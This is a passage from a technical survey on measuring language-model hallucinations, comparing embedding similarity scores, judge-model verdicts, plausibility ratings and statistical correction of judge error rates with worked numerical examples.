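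Changing names has more effect. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, replaced the names of people and countries throughout film summaries without changing the plots. The average cosine similarity between two versions of a summary fell to between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the encoder. They treat this sensitivity to names as a bias because they want to compare plots. It is useful for checking factual answers, where the name may be the whole answer. But they replaced every name in a text, and a hallucinated answer may contain only one wrong name.

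A shared name can also make contradictory texts score as close. In one example, a man called Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second story tells the same events in other words with a different name, and a third has Alejandro hunt the bird and eat it. Thirteen of the 14 encoders placed the third story closer to the first than the second was. Manchanda and Shivaswamy solve this by deleting names before encoding. That works for plots, but it would fail for factual answers, since "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" would become the same text.

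### How close the false answers come

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) tries to predict which hallucinations an encoder can detect. It defines a question's plausibility region as the vectors of all answers that stay on topic and share vocabulary, names and sentence structure with correct ones. An answer that invents an institution or a mechanism should be detectable because its vector should fall outside this region. A false answer inside the region should be undetectable from its vector, and one of the paper's examples is "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. The definition gives no way to calculate the region's boundary, so it is more useful for explaining why a method failed on a dataset than for classifying new answers.

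To test the idea, Marín collected 212 questions in nine subjects, including programming, medicine, finance and geography. One English-speaking non-expert wrote a false answer to each from memory, keeping it within 20% of the correct answer's length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second set of false answers. For comparison, the study used 500 pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers came from ChatGPT, which was instructed to hallucinate. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the true and false answers to the same question.

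| Encoder | Human-made false answers | Model-made false answers | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.722 | 0.858 | 0.114 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.766 | 0.888 | 0.104 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.845 | 0.918 | 0.453 |
| gte-small | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.777 |

The numbers in the table are the average embedding scores the false answers would get if the correct answer were the only reference. With gte-small, the average score for either new kind of false answer would pass the 0.85 cut-off used in *BEACON*. Marín didn't measure how high a second true answer, worded differently, would score, so the table shows that false answers score high, but not that they score as high as true ones.

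False answers written by Claude were closer to the true answers than false answers written by people were, with every encoder. Claude's are also more relevant, since the answers under test come from models, although Claude wrote them on request, not by mistake.

Detection depended on the subject. When answers in a subject follow a template, the non-expert tended to keep the template and fill it with wrong content. One false answer, for example, says the database command GROUP BY splits a query among machines, when it combines rows that share a value. In subjects that call for an explanation, the false answers used vocabulary from a related topic, as when one described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as correcting the folding of proteins. The true answer was closer to the question than the false one in 56.9% of template pairs and 87.8% of the other pairs, where chance is 50%. One person wrote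 all of these answers, so part of the gap may reflect what that person knew.

Comparing each answer with its question by cosine similarity gives an AUROC of 0.365 on TruthfulQA and 0.941 on HaluEval. Having only the question makes the encoder's task much harder on TruthfulQA. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the encoder can detect that "Sydney" is wrong only if its embeddings reflect which city is the capital. With the reference answer "Canberra", the embeddings only have to distinguish the two cities.

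A classifier that Marín trained directly on the TruthfulQA vectors reached 0.731, so the vectors contain information that the cosine doesn't use. That information may not be about truth. Marín attributes the result to style, because the dataset's true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones.

### Separating wording from meaning

Frias built a small set of texts to measure the effects of wording and meaning separately. Each original sentence has four kinds of variant. Here are invented examples for the instruction "Close the valve before starting the pump":

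| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Shut the valve before starting the pump" | "First cut off the flow, then switch the machine on" |
| Opposite meaning | "Open the valve before starting the pump" | "First let the fluid through, then switch the machine on" |

If someone writes a test set naturally, it will contain mostly agreements in different wording and contradictions in similar wording. On those two kinds alone, the AUROC for telling agreement from contradiction was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every contradiction scored closer to its original than any agreement did. When Frias used all four kinds and held the overlap fixed, the same encoders had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815.

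The most useful comparison for a checker is between a complete reversal of the original text and a paraphrase that shares just as many words with it. On this comparison, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. This counts against the strongest version of Marín's claim, that this kind of geometry can't in principle catch false answers that fit the frame of a true one. Some encoders can catch many of them, at least when the checker has a true text to compare with.

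It is much harder to turn this ability into a verdict with one cut-off. The best cut-offs for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. Frias also tried five cut-offs taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on agreements and accuracy on contradictions, had a median of 52.5% and never exceeded 70%.

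One of the cut-offs comes from LlamaIndex, a framework for building applications on language models. One of its components accepts an answer as correct if the cosine is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, this component accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in the test. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The component works almost exactly like an embedding score with a fixed cut-off, but the "answers" were variants of short instructions and hypotheses, and the test deliberately included many difficult pairs. Acceptance rates on factual questions could be quite different.

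Frias also examined a guard in use that is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same thing. It compares the two versions and intervenes if their cosine is below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, which had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite, with a cosine of 0.9608, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it.

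A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this guard, because faithful rewrites scored from 0.869 to 0.993, in the same range as the harmful changes. The guard handled some other changes even worse than negation. Changing a quantity or unit usually left the text closer to the original than a faithful rewrite was, with AUROCs of 0.160 and 0.067 on two sets of texts. Weakening "must" to "should" gave AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125.

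These numbers all come from one author and small samples. The balanced set has ten pairs of each kind for each of two tasks, and the best AUROC, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the texts, one annotator labeled them, and language-model agents rather than independent people reviewed the main claims. The evidence that some encoders do much better than others is therefore more useful than the exact values. An evaluator can repeat the matched comparison with the encoder they plan to use.

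### Opposite results on HaluEval

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, found that embeddings failed completely on HaluEval, where Marín found that cosine similarity worked very well. Sinha studied systems that answer from retrieved documents, and defined a hallucination as an answer that is unfaithful to those documents. The method flags an answer if it is too far from the source document. Sinha set the cut-off to catch about 95% of hallucinations and counted how many faithful answers the method also flagged.

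| Dataset | Method | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | combined score | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | BGE-base embeddings | 94% | 100% |
| HaluEval | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | combined score | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | combined score | 97% | 50% |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

The combined score averages the embedding distance with scores from an entailment model and a token-matching method, so the RAGTruth and WikiBio rates don't measure embeddings alone. Both rates are also uncertain, because the RAGTruth rate depends on only 65 sound answers and the WikiBio rate on about 19 sound texts (about 92% of the 238 contained hallucinations).

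The judge flagged only 7% of the sound answers, compared with 100% for the paper's own detector, but it also missed a third of the hallucinations. For a fairer comparison, Sinha estimated that the detector, if set to catch only 67% of the hallucinations, would still flag about 78% of the sound answers. The judge was clearly better on this dataset, but it was far from the gold standard the paper calls it.

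Marín's 0.941 measures closeness to the question, while Sinha's embedding score measures closeness only to the document. The choice of encoder doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested BGE-base. With its embeddings, Marín divided the answer's angle from the question by its angle from the document, and this ratio had an AUROC of 0.823 on HaluEval. Sinha's document-only score was uninformative with the same encoder.

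The studies also measured success differently. Sinha's rule must catch 95% of hallucinations, so unlike an AUROC, it depends on a single cut-off, which has to be low enough to catch nearly all the difficult ones. If the scores of hallucinations and sound answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.941 would flag about 29% of sound answers under this rule. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still flag many sound answers, but this doesn't explain a rate of 100%. When Sinha's target was 80%, the detector flagged 90% of sound answers, which is worse than flagging 80% of all answers at random.

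Answer length may explain why the document score did so badly. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set average 66 characters and the true ones 14. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer. A true answer of one or two words can hardly resemble a whole document, but a false answer in a full sentence can repeat much of the document's vocabulary. If Sinha used this part of HaluEval, as seems likely, short answers may have scored lower because of their length.

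Length also makes Marín's 0.941 less impressive. *Chainpoll* warns that a measure could easily separate HaluEval's two groups by length and still be useless on naturally occurring hallucinations. But length doesn't explain why the true answer was closer to the question in 88% to 97% of Marín's pairs, since a longer false answer has more room to repeat the question's words and might be expected to be closer. Marín's paper suggests that the instruction to fabricate leaves traces in the text but doesn't identify them, so this result needs an independent check.

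Sinha describes HaluEval's false answers as real hallucinations, in contrast to the swapped answers from Natural Questions, but ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request. Sinha also argues that embeddings will become less effective as models improve, because better models' errors are more plausible. That may well be true, but the evidence is a comparison of GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers, and those datasets differ in much more than model quality.

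Neither study scored answers against short reference answers. Together they show that a detector's result on HaluEval is weak evidence of how well an embedding score will work elsewhere.

### Attempts at repair

Frias tried three simple repairs for the guard. The first replaced its encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the matched comparison, but the result stayed at about chance. The second considered shared wording as well as the cosine. It scored 0.750 on one set of texts but 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session, where 0.5 is chance. Faithful rewrites in the new set shared anywhere from very few to most of their words with the originals, so the old relation between wording and meaning no longer held. The third repair used an entailment model, whose AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533 between the same two sets. An evaluator who tests a repair only on home-made examples could easily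 miss such a drop.

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary encoder to turn the sentences of a trusted collection into vectors, then record the step from each vector to the next. A passage looks suspect if its steps differ from those in similar parts of the collection. On altered passages from US federal regulations, with half of the cases set aside as too uncertain, the method caught 98.6% of the alterations among the rest, compared with 75.1% for plain cosine. The advantage disappeared on answers that a model had written without access to the text, where the F1 score was about 84% for the new method and 86% for cosine. The method also needs a large body of continuous prose, so it can't be used when the only reference is a short answer such as "Canberra".

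Other researchers retrain the encoder. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained MPNet to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On NevIR, which requires an encoder to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries, accuracy rose from 8% to 41%, compared with 25% for chance. The average over 56 general datasets fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score for retrieving documents dropped from 43.1 to 35.8. This training should help with negated answers, but it wasn't designed for wrong names or numbers.

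*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) proposes an encoder that takes the question into account when it encodes an answer. Training uses triplets with an answer *a*, an answer *p* that agrees with it on the requested fact, and an answer *n* that doesn't. The loss for one triplet is

loss = max(0, cos(*a*, *n*) − cos(*a*, *p*) + 0.2)

The training loss reaches zero once the agreeing answer's cosine is at least 0.2 higher than the other answer's. Because the question is part of the input, the encoder can learn to ignore a remark about parliament when the question asks only for a capital. It would presumably ignore a false remark too. In the paper, the encoder is meant for comparing several answers from one model, where it also groups identical false answers together. Closeness therefore indicates agreement rather than truth, but if one of the two texts is a verified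 reference, the evaluator wants to measure agreement with it.

The most direct attempt to make an encoder sensitive to facts is FOF-80M, which Adeola (2026) trained in *Focus On Facts* on a different kind of triplet. Each triplet has an original passage, a rewrite that keeps all its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one triplet, the original describes particles moving near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy says beryllium. The results below show how the encoder performed on 8,327 held-out triplets before and after this training.

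| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine with the faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average cosine with the false near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Triplets in which the faithful rewrite is closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

The first column is direct evidence that a false text can score much closer than a true one, which Marín's cosines couldn't show. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and longer rewrites did worse, so length contributed to the gap. But even in the quarter of triplets whose rewrites expanded least, the false near-copy scored 0.12 closer on average. A language model generated the texts, and no person checked whether the rewrites kept every fact.

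After training, the faithful rewrite's average cosine became higher than the near-copy's, but the near-copy still scores higher in about 71% of triplets. An evaluator using this encoder would still rank many false near-copies above true rewrites.

Adeola reports that the new encoder gives high cosines to almost all pairs of texts. Sentences that contradict each other average 0.80, up from 0.30. A classifier that used its vectors to label pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral was right 53% of the time, down from 71%. When two texts share many names, their cosine can be high even if one makes false claims about how the named people or things are related. The cosine between a football article and a summary that experts had rated as largely unfaithful rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

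The encoder also penalizes omissions. The experts judged another football summary entirely faithful, but its cosine fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out details from the article. This is a serious problem for short references, since the encoder is trained to score whether both texts contain exactly the same facts. "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1927" contains a fact that "Canberra" doesn't, so the encoder may score it lower even though the date is right.

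## Reading the verdict and the embedding score together

A false answer worded almost like the reference can get a higher embedding score than a true answer worded differently, so the score shouldn't overrule the judge. An evaluator can use both by grouping answers by the judge's verdict and then sorting each group by score.

### The four combinations

The judge's verdict and a cut-off on the embedding score divide the answers into four groups. The counts below are for an invented set of 200 answers and a cut-off of 0.8.

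| Verdict | Embedding score | Likely contents | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Close | The reference, or something worded much like it | 120 |
| Correct | Far | A rewording, a true elaboration or a mistake by the judge | 20 |
| Incorrect | Close | A plausible hallucination, such as "Sydney" for "Canberra" | 45 |
| Incorrect | Far | An off-topic answer or a wild guess | 15 |

The judge rejected 60 of the 200 answers, so the incorrect rate is 30%. Of those 60, 45 are close to a reference, which gives a plausible-hallucination rate of 22.5% of all answers. The score is used only to grade answers that the judge has already rejected, not to decide whether an answer is true. "Sydney" has a high score and would have passed a simple cut-off, but here it counts as a plausible hallucination because the judge rejected it.

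Moving the cut-off changes the plausible-hallucination rate and leaves the incorrect rate alone. The other rows in this table are invented too.

| Cut-off | Correct, close | Correct, far | Incorrect, close | Incorrect, far | Incorrect rate | Plausible-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 132 | 8 | 54 | 6 | 30% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 20 | 45 | 15 | 30% | 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 88 | 52 | 27 | 33 | 30% | 13.5% |

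The plausible-hallucination rate doubles from the strictest cut-off to the loosest, even though the answers and verdicts stay the same. Changing the encoder could have a similar effect. It therefore makes sense to report the incorrect rate as the main result and to give the encoder and cut-off with the plausible-hallucination rate.

The judge's mistakes affect both rates. Suppose seven of the 60 rejected answers are actually correct. Six in seven of the answers the judge accepted have high embedding scores. If the same is true of these seven, six of them are among the 45 answers counted as plausible hallucinations, and the rate of plausible hallucinations should be 19.5% instead of 22.5%. False answers that the judge accepted are harder to find, because those with high embedding scores are among the 120 that look fine on both measures.

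If the judge can answer only yes or no, the "incorrect, far" group will also contain abstentions, so the judge still needs a separate label for them.

### Does closeness measure plausibility?

The plausible-hallucination rate is based on the assumption that a wrong answer close to the truth is believable and one far from it isn't, which has exceptions. If the reference is "The Second World War ended in 1945", the answer "The Second World War ended in 1045" is absurd but differs by only one digit. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Australia has no official capital, and parliament alternates between Sydney and Melbourne" would probably score much lower than "Sydney", yet some readers would believe it.

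*Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) defines plausibility as how likely an answer appears to be correct, whether or not it is. In the paper's example, New York is a more plausible capital of the United States than Memphis because it is more prominent. Prominence differs from closeness in meaning to "Washington, D.C.", though the two may often occur together.

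Llama-3.3-70B wrote ten wrong answers to each of 10,000 factual questions, scored their plausibility from 0 to 100, and compared them in pairs. To check the comparisons, six people in two groups of three judged 500 pairs from 100 questions. The majority agreed with the model on 79.2% of the pairs, with 87% agreement on easy items and 69% on hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. The six people knew the correct answers and could look things up, so they were estimating what might fool someone else.

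No published study appears to compare people's ratings of how believable a hallucination is with embedding scores for the same answers. Mozafari and colleagues' dataset would allow a partial test because it includes both correct and wrong answers, but its plausibility scores come from a model.

The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where wrong options have to attract people. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark of role play across cultures, uses cosine similarity to the correct answer to measure how plausible its wrong options are. Models did worse on the 20% of questions with the closest wrong options than on the 20% with the most distant ones. This supports using closeness to measure what confuses models, but that may not be what convinces people.

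Models have been weak predictors of people's choices. In *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2023), the rank correlation between a model's confidence in each wrong option and the share of test-takers who chose it was only 0.25. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models simulate students taking mathematics tests. The simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on about 31% to 47% of the questions, only modestly above chance. Neither study used embeddings, but given their results, it is risky to assume that a score computed without human data will track what people believe.

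People may also find an answer believable for reasons unrelated to how close it is to the truth. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) lists several reasons students choose wrong options. One is overlap between related concepts, which an encoder might detect. Others, such as familiar wording and a habit of applying a rule too broadly, depend on the student.

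The text around an answer can also change how people judge it, though an embedding score for the answer alone would stay the same. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), many users accepted "30" as an answer about baseball teams when the correct number was 15. The system had shown them a passage that contained both numbers, and the phrase "A total of 30 teams" misled them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a model's argument for or against an answer changes how plausible people think the answer is. In the paper's examples, one average rating fell by 1.2 points and another rose by 0.6.

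Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) had five people rate each answer option from "impossible" to "very likely". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.64 on general common-sense questions and 0.46 on questions about social situations.

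Even so, an evaluator who cares about believability can get ratings for a sample with little work. In *Knowledge-Driven Distractor Generation for Cloze-style Multiple Choice Questions* (2020), three people first decided whether an option was wrong, then rated each wrong one as obviously wrong, somewhat plausible or plausible. Their agreement on plausibility had a kappa of 0.65. The four-way table follows the same order, and in the invented set people would need to rate only the 60 rejected answers.

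### Plausibility judged by a rubric

A judge model can also assess plausibility directly if it has a rule for doing so. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters for 15 kinds of facts, such as the maker of a product or the father of a person. A judge with web search then examined the 13,960 answers that didn't match the recorded answer. It rated 11,298 (80.9%) as plausible, and the rates for individual models ranged from 78.5% to 84.9%.

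An answer was plausible under this rubric if it named a real thing of the right kind. Nike, for example, was a plausible maker for a camera part called the iISO flash shoe. One model replied to a question about an athlete's position with a job title at the publisher Condé Nast, which was not plausible. People who applied the same rubric to 120 answers agreed with the judge on 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

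The 80.9% can't be compared with the 45 out of 60 in the invented set. For the capital of Australia, the rubric would accept "Reykjavik" because it is a real city, although few readers would believe that answer. But it rejects "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin because no publicly known person has that name. A reader who didn't know the family could easily believe that answer, and an encoder might well place it close to the true one, Moshe Menuhin.

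Some of the 13,960 answers may not have been errors. Lu and colleagues note that a person can have more than one occupation and that a company's chief executive can change, so an answer may be valid without matching the recorded one. The rate also depends on the questions. Models gave a real answer of the right kind more often when asked for countries or product makers than when asked for people's parents, whose names they often invented.

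In another experiment, Lu and colleagues made up people, companies and places and asked models about them. One model named Golan Vekstein as the chief executive of Dalete Systems, one of the made-up companies. Most people would call this a plausible hallucination, but it can't have an embedding score because there is no true answer to compare it with.

Work on reasoning offers a rule that looks much like the "incorrect, close" group. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, scored the explanations that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave for its answers. They called an explanation hallucinated if

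plausibility ≥ 4 and faithfulness ≤ 2

Faithfulness here means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Requiring both conditions is sensible, since a convincing but false explanation is more dangerous than an obviously bad one. But both scores come from formulas that use surface features and don't check whether the reasoning is right. The plausibility score rises when the explanation reaches 10 tokens and again at 20, and when it contains words such as "first" and "second". The faithfulness score rises when the explanation contains the model's answer or words such as "because".

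Both formulas also give higher scores for some of the same things, such as repeating words from the question, so the scores will tend to rise together and the rule will rarely apply. The rule flagged 0.5% of 999 explanations, which is too low to reflect how often the model was wrong, since its reported accuracy was a little over 70%. An embedding score and a verdict could have a similar problem if the judge is influenced by how closely an answer resembles the reference.

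### Filters and human review

Embedding scores take little compute, so they could be used as a first filter to avoid some judge calls. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detectors, lists these calls among the drawbacks of methods that work only from text.

Suppose the evaluator accepts every close answer in the invented set and sends only the other 35 to the judge. The judge rejects 15 of them, and the measured rate is 7.5% instead of 30% because the filter has accepted all 45 plausible hallucinations. If the evaluator instead rejects every far answer and sends only the 165 close ones to the judge, the rate becomes 40%, because the filter has rejected 20 answers that the judge would have accepted.

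A filter can do better on short answers. In the HalluHunter test, sending a judge only the answers that the encoder flagged would have cut judge calls by about 40% and let through five of the 238 wrong answers. The filter would probably miss many more errors in full sentences with one false detail. Exact match is a safer first filter for accepting answers, since it accepts "Canberra" but not "Sydney". The judge should also grade a random sample of the answers that the chosen filter accepts.

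Reviewers can use disagreement between the verdict and the score to choose which answers to read. The "correct, far" group is the best place to start because it has only 20 answers, and each either differs harmlessly from the reference in wording or detail or is one the judge wrongly accepted. The 45 "incorrect, close" answers may include sound ones that the judge rejected. Reading both groups covers 65 answers, about a third of the set, but misses any false answer that the judge accepted and the encoder placed close to a reference. To look for those, the reviewer also needs to read a random sample of the other 120 accepted answers.

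### Trained combinations

An evaluator can train a classifier to combine several signals instead of choosing a rule by hand. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this for cases where the detector has no reference answer. They had a model answer each question several times, usually ten, and computed two kinds of signal from the answers.

Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A program groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above a cut-off. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

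semantic entropy = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Ten answers split evenly between two groups have an entropy of about 0.69. If all ten are in one group, the entropy is zero, even if all ten are wrong. The entropy was zero for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated, depending on the dataset.

Token uncertainty measures how low a probability the model gave each token it chose. It can help when the answers all mean the same thing, because a model may repeat a wrong date while giving its digits fairly low probabilities. Among questions with only one group of answers, median token uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of those hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the typical sound answer.

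Pawar and colleagues combined the signals in two ways. Their Gated method uses semantic entropy if there are at least two groups and otherwise uses a classifier trained on token uncertainty. For every question, their Stacked method gives both kinds of signal to one classifier. Both classifiers are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total to a probability. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4, with one version of each trained method.

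| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Token uncertainty | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.611 |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.409 | 0.516 |
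| Questions about long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.802 |

Token uncertainty alone was the best of the four on four datasets and at most 0.04 behind on the others, so training a combination brought little benefit for this model. Stacked did better across all the models taken together. Over 26 model-dataset pairs, some version of Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 and was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. Gated led in three. These rankings are uncertain because the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's on every dataset. Most datasets had only 150 to 200 labeled examples, and the one on long documents had 30.

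Pawar and colleagues also measured how many hallucinations each method caught when it could wrongly flag at most a set share of sound answers, from 1% to 15%. Raising that limit from 5% to 15% let the methods catch considerably more hallucinations on the finance questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but hardly any more on the financial summaries or long documents. A team with time to review more false alarms would gain little on those two.

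The study uses embeddings to compare a model's answers with each other, not with a reference, and uses GPT-4.1 as a judge only to label the training and test data. It therefore doesn't combine a verdict with an embedding score in the sense used here. GPT-4.1 followed one of four labeling procedures, depending on what reference information a task had. Two compared the answer with an expected answer, and one checked a summary against its source. In the fourth, called "blind", GPT-4.1 was given only the question and the answer and had to rely on its own knowledge. A detector that does well against blind labels may only be reproducing GPT-4.1's judgments, including its factual errors.

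*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that different signals can complement each other. Its logistic regressions were trained on the scores of several detectors for 5,000 images. Adding a detector of a different type to four others raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.05 to 0.66. This area measures how well a detector finds hallucinations without false alarms. These detectors need access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give.

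An evaluator with reference answers could fit the same kind of classifier to human labels, using the judge's verdict, its stated confidence and the embedding score as inputs. To check whether the embedding score helps, the evaluator could fit the classifier again without it and compare the two on answers not used in training. If the two perform equally well, the score adds nothing to the judge's verdict and confidence.

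## Estimating a hallucination rate from an imperfect judge

A judge's mistakes bias the measured hallucination rate, and an evaluator can calculate the bias from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that the judge flags, or one minus the false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of all other answers, including abstentions, that it passes, or one minus the false-positive rate.

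### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. It flags 180 of the hallucinations and 120 of the other 800 answers. The raw rate is therefore 30%, although the true rate is 20%.

With θ for the true rate, the same calculation is

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is the hallucinations that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

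true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers, an evaluator who knows its two error rates can estimate the hallucination rate as (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. That paper uses it to estimate accuracy, so "positive" there means a correct answer, but the algebra is the same.

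The raw rate from the judge in the example is too high when fewer than 60% of the answers are hallucinations and too low when more than 60% are. At 60%, the judge's misses and false alarms cancel. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, people found hallucinations in 30.3% of the answers to TriviaQA and 72.3% of the answers to HotpotQA. This judge would flag 37.7% and 69.2%, shrinking the gap between the two datasets from 42 points to about 32.

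### When the denominator is small

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge separates hallucinations from sound answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds at the same rate.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the formula's denominator is 0.20. When the true rate is 20%, this judge flags 44% of answers on average, and the formula converts that 44% back to 20%. But dividing by 0.20 also multiplies any error in the flagged rate by five. With 1,000 answers, chance alone can move the flagged rate by about three points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 35%, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly.

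The formula can also give impossible results. If this judge flagged only 38% of answers, the corrected rate would be −10%. Negative rates occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether items that models recommend exist in a catalog. For the MovieLens catalog, the specificity estimate depended on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Replacing a negative rate with zero would hide the fact that the evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates well enough.

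### Getting the error rates from people

To estimate the judge's error rates, the evaluator has people label a random sample of the answers that the judge also grades. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 40 hallucinations. If the judge flags 36 of these and passes 136 of the 160 sound answers, its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 0.85.

The sample has to be chosen at random, regardless of the judge's verdict. If people instead read 100 flagged and 100 passed answers, they would find about 60 hallucinations in the first group and 3 in the second, using the rates in the example. Counting these 200 labels as they stand would give a misleading sensitivity of 60/63, or 95%, and a misleading specificity of 97/137, or 71%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all answers.

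The people labeling the answers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labeling form and acknowledges that this pulls human labels toward the verdict. A judge tested against those labels will look more accurate than it is.

### Intervals and sample size

A small human-labeled sample leaves the judge's error rates uncertain. The judge flagged 36 of 40 hallucinations, so a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%. It passed 136 of 160 sound answers, which gives an interval of about 79% to 90% for its specificity.

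Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties with the uncertainty in the flagged rate. Let *p* be the flagged rate among the *n* answers that only the judge graded, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the numbers of hallucinations and sound answers in the human sample. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

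In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00051 and 0.00009. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.00144, and 1.96 times its square root is 0.074. The estimate is 20%, plus or minus 7.4 points. An interval computed from the raw rate alone runs from 27.2% to 32.8%, which looks much more precise but doesn't contain the true rate.

The specificity term is the largest because four in five answers are sound, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many answers. If the evaluator had deliberately collected 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers, the margin would widen to about 8.5 points.

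To reduce the margin to five points, the variance must be (0.05/1.96)², or 0.00065. The terms in the brackets must then add up to 0.00065 × 0.75², or 0.000366. The 1,000 verdicts account for 0.00021 of this, which leaves 0.000156 for the human sample. For a random sample of *m* answers, the other two terms add up to 0.12/*m*, so *m* must be about 770.

The evaluator would need fewer labels without the judge. If people label 246 random answers and the evaluator reports the share that are hallucinations, the margin is also five points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but in this example it wastes most of the human effort.

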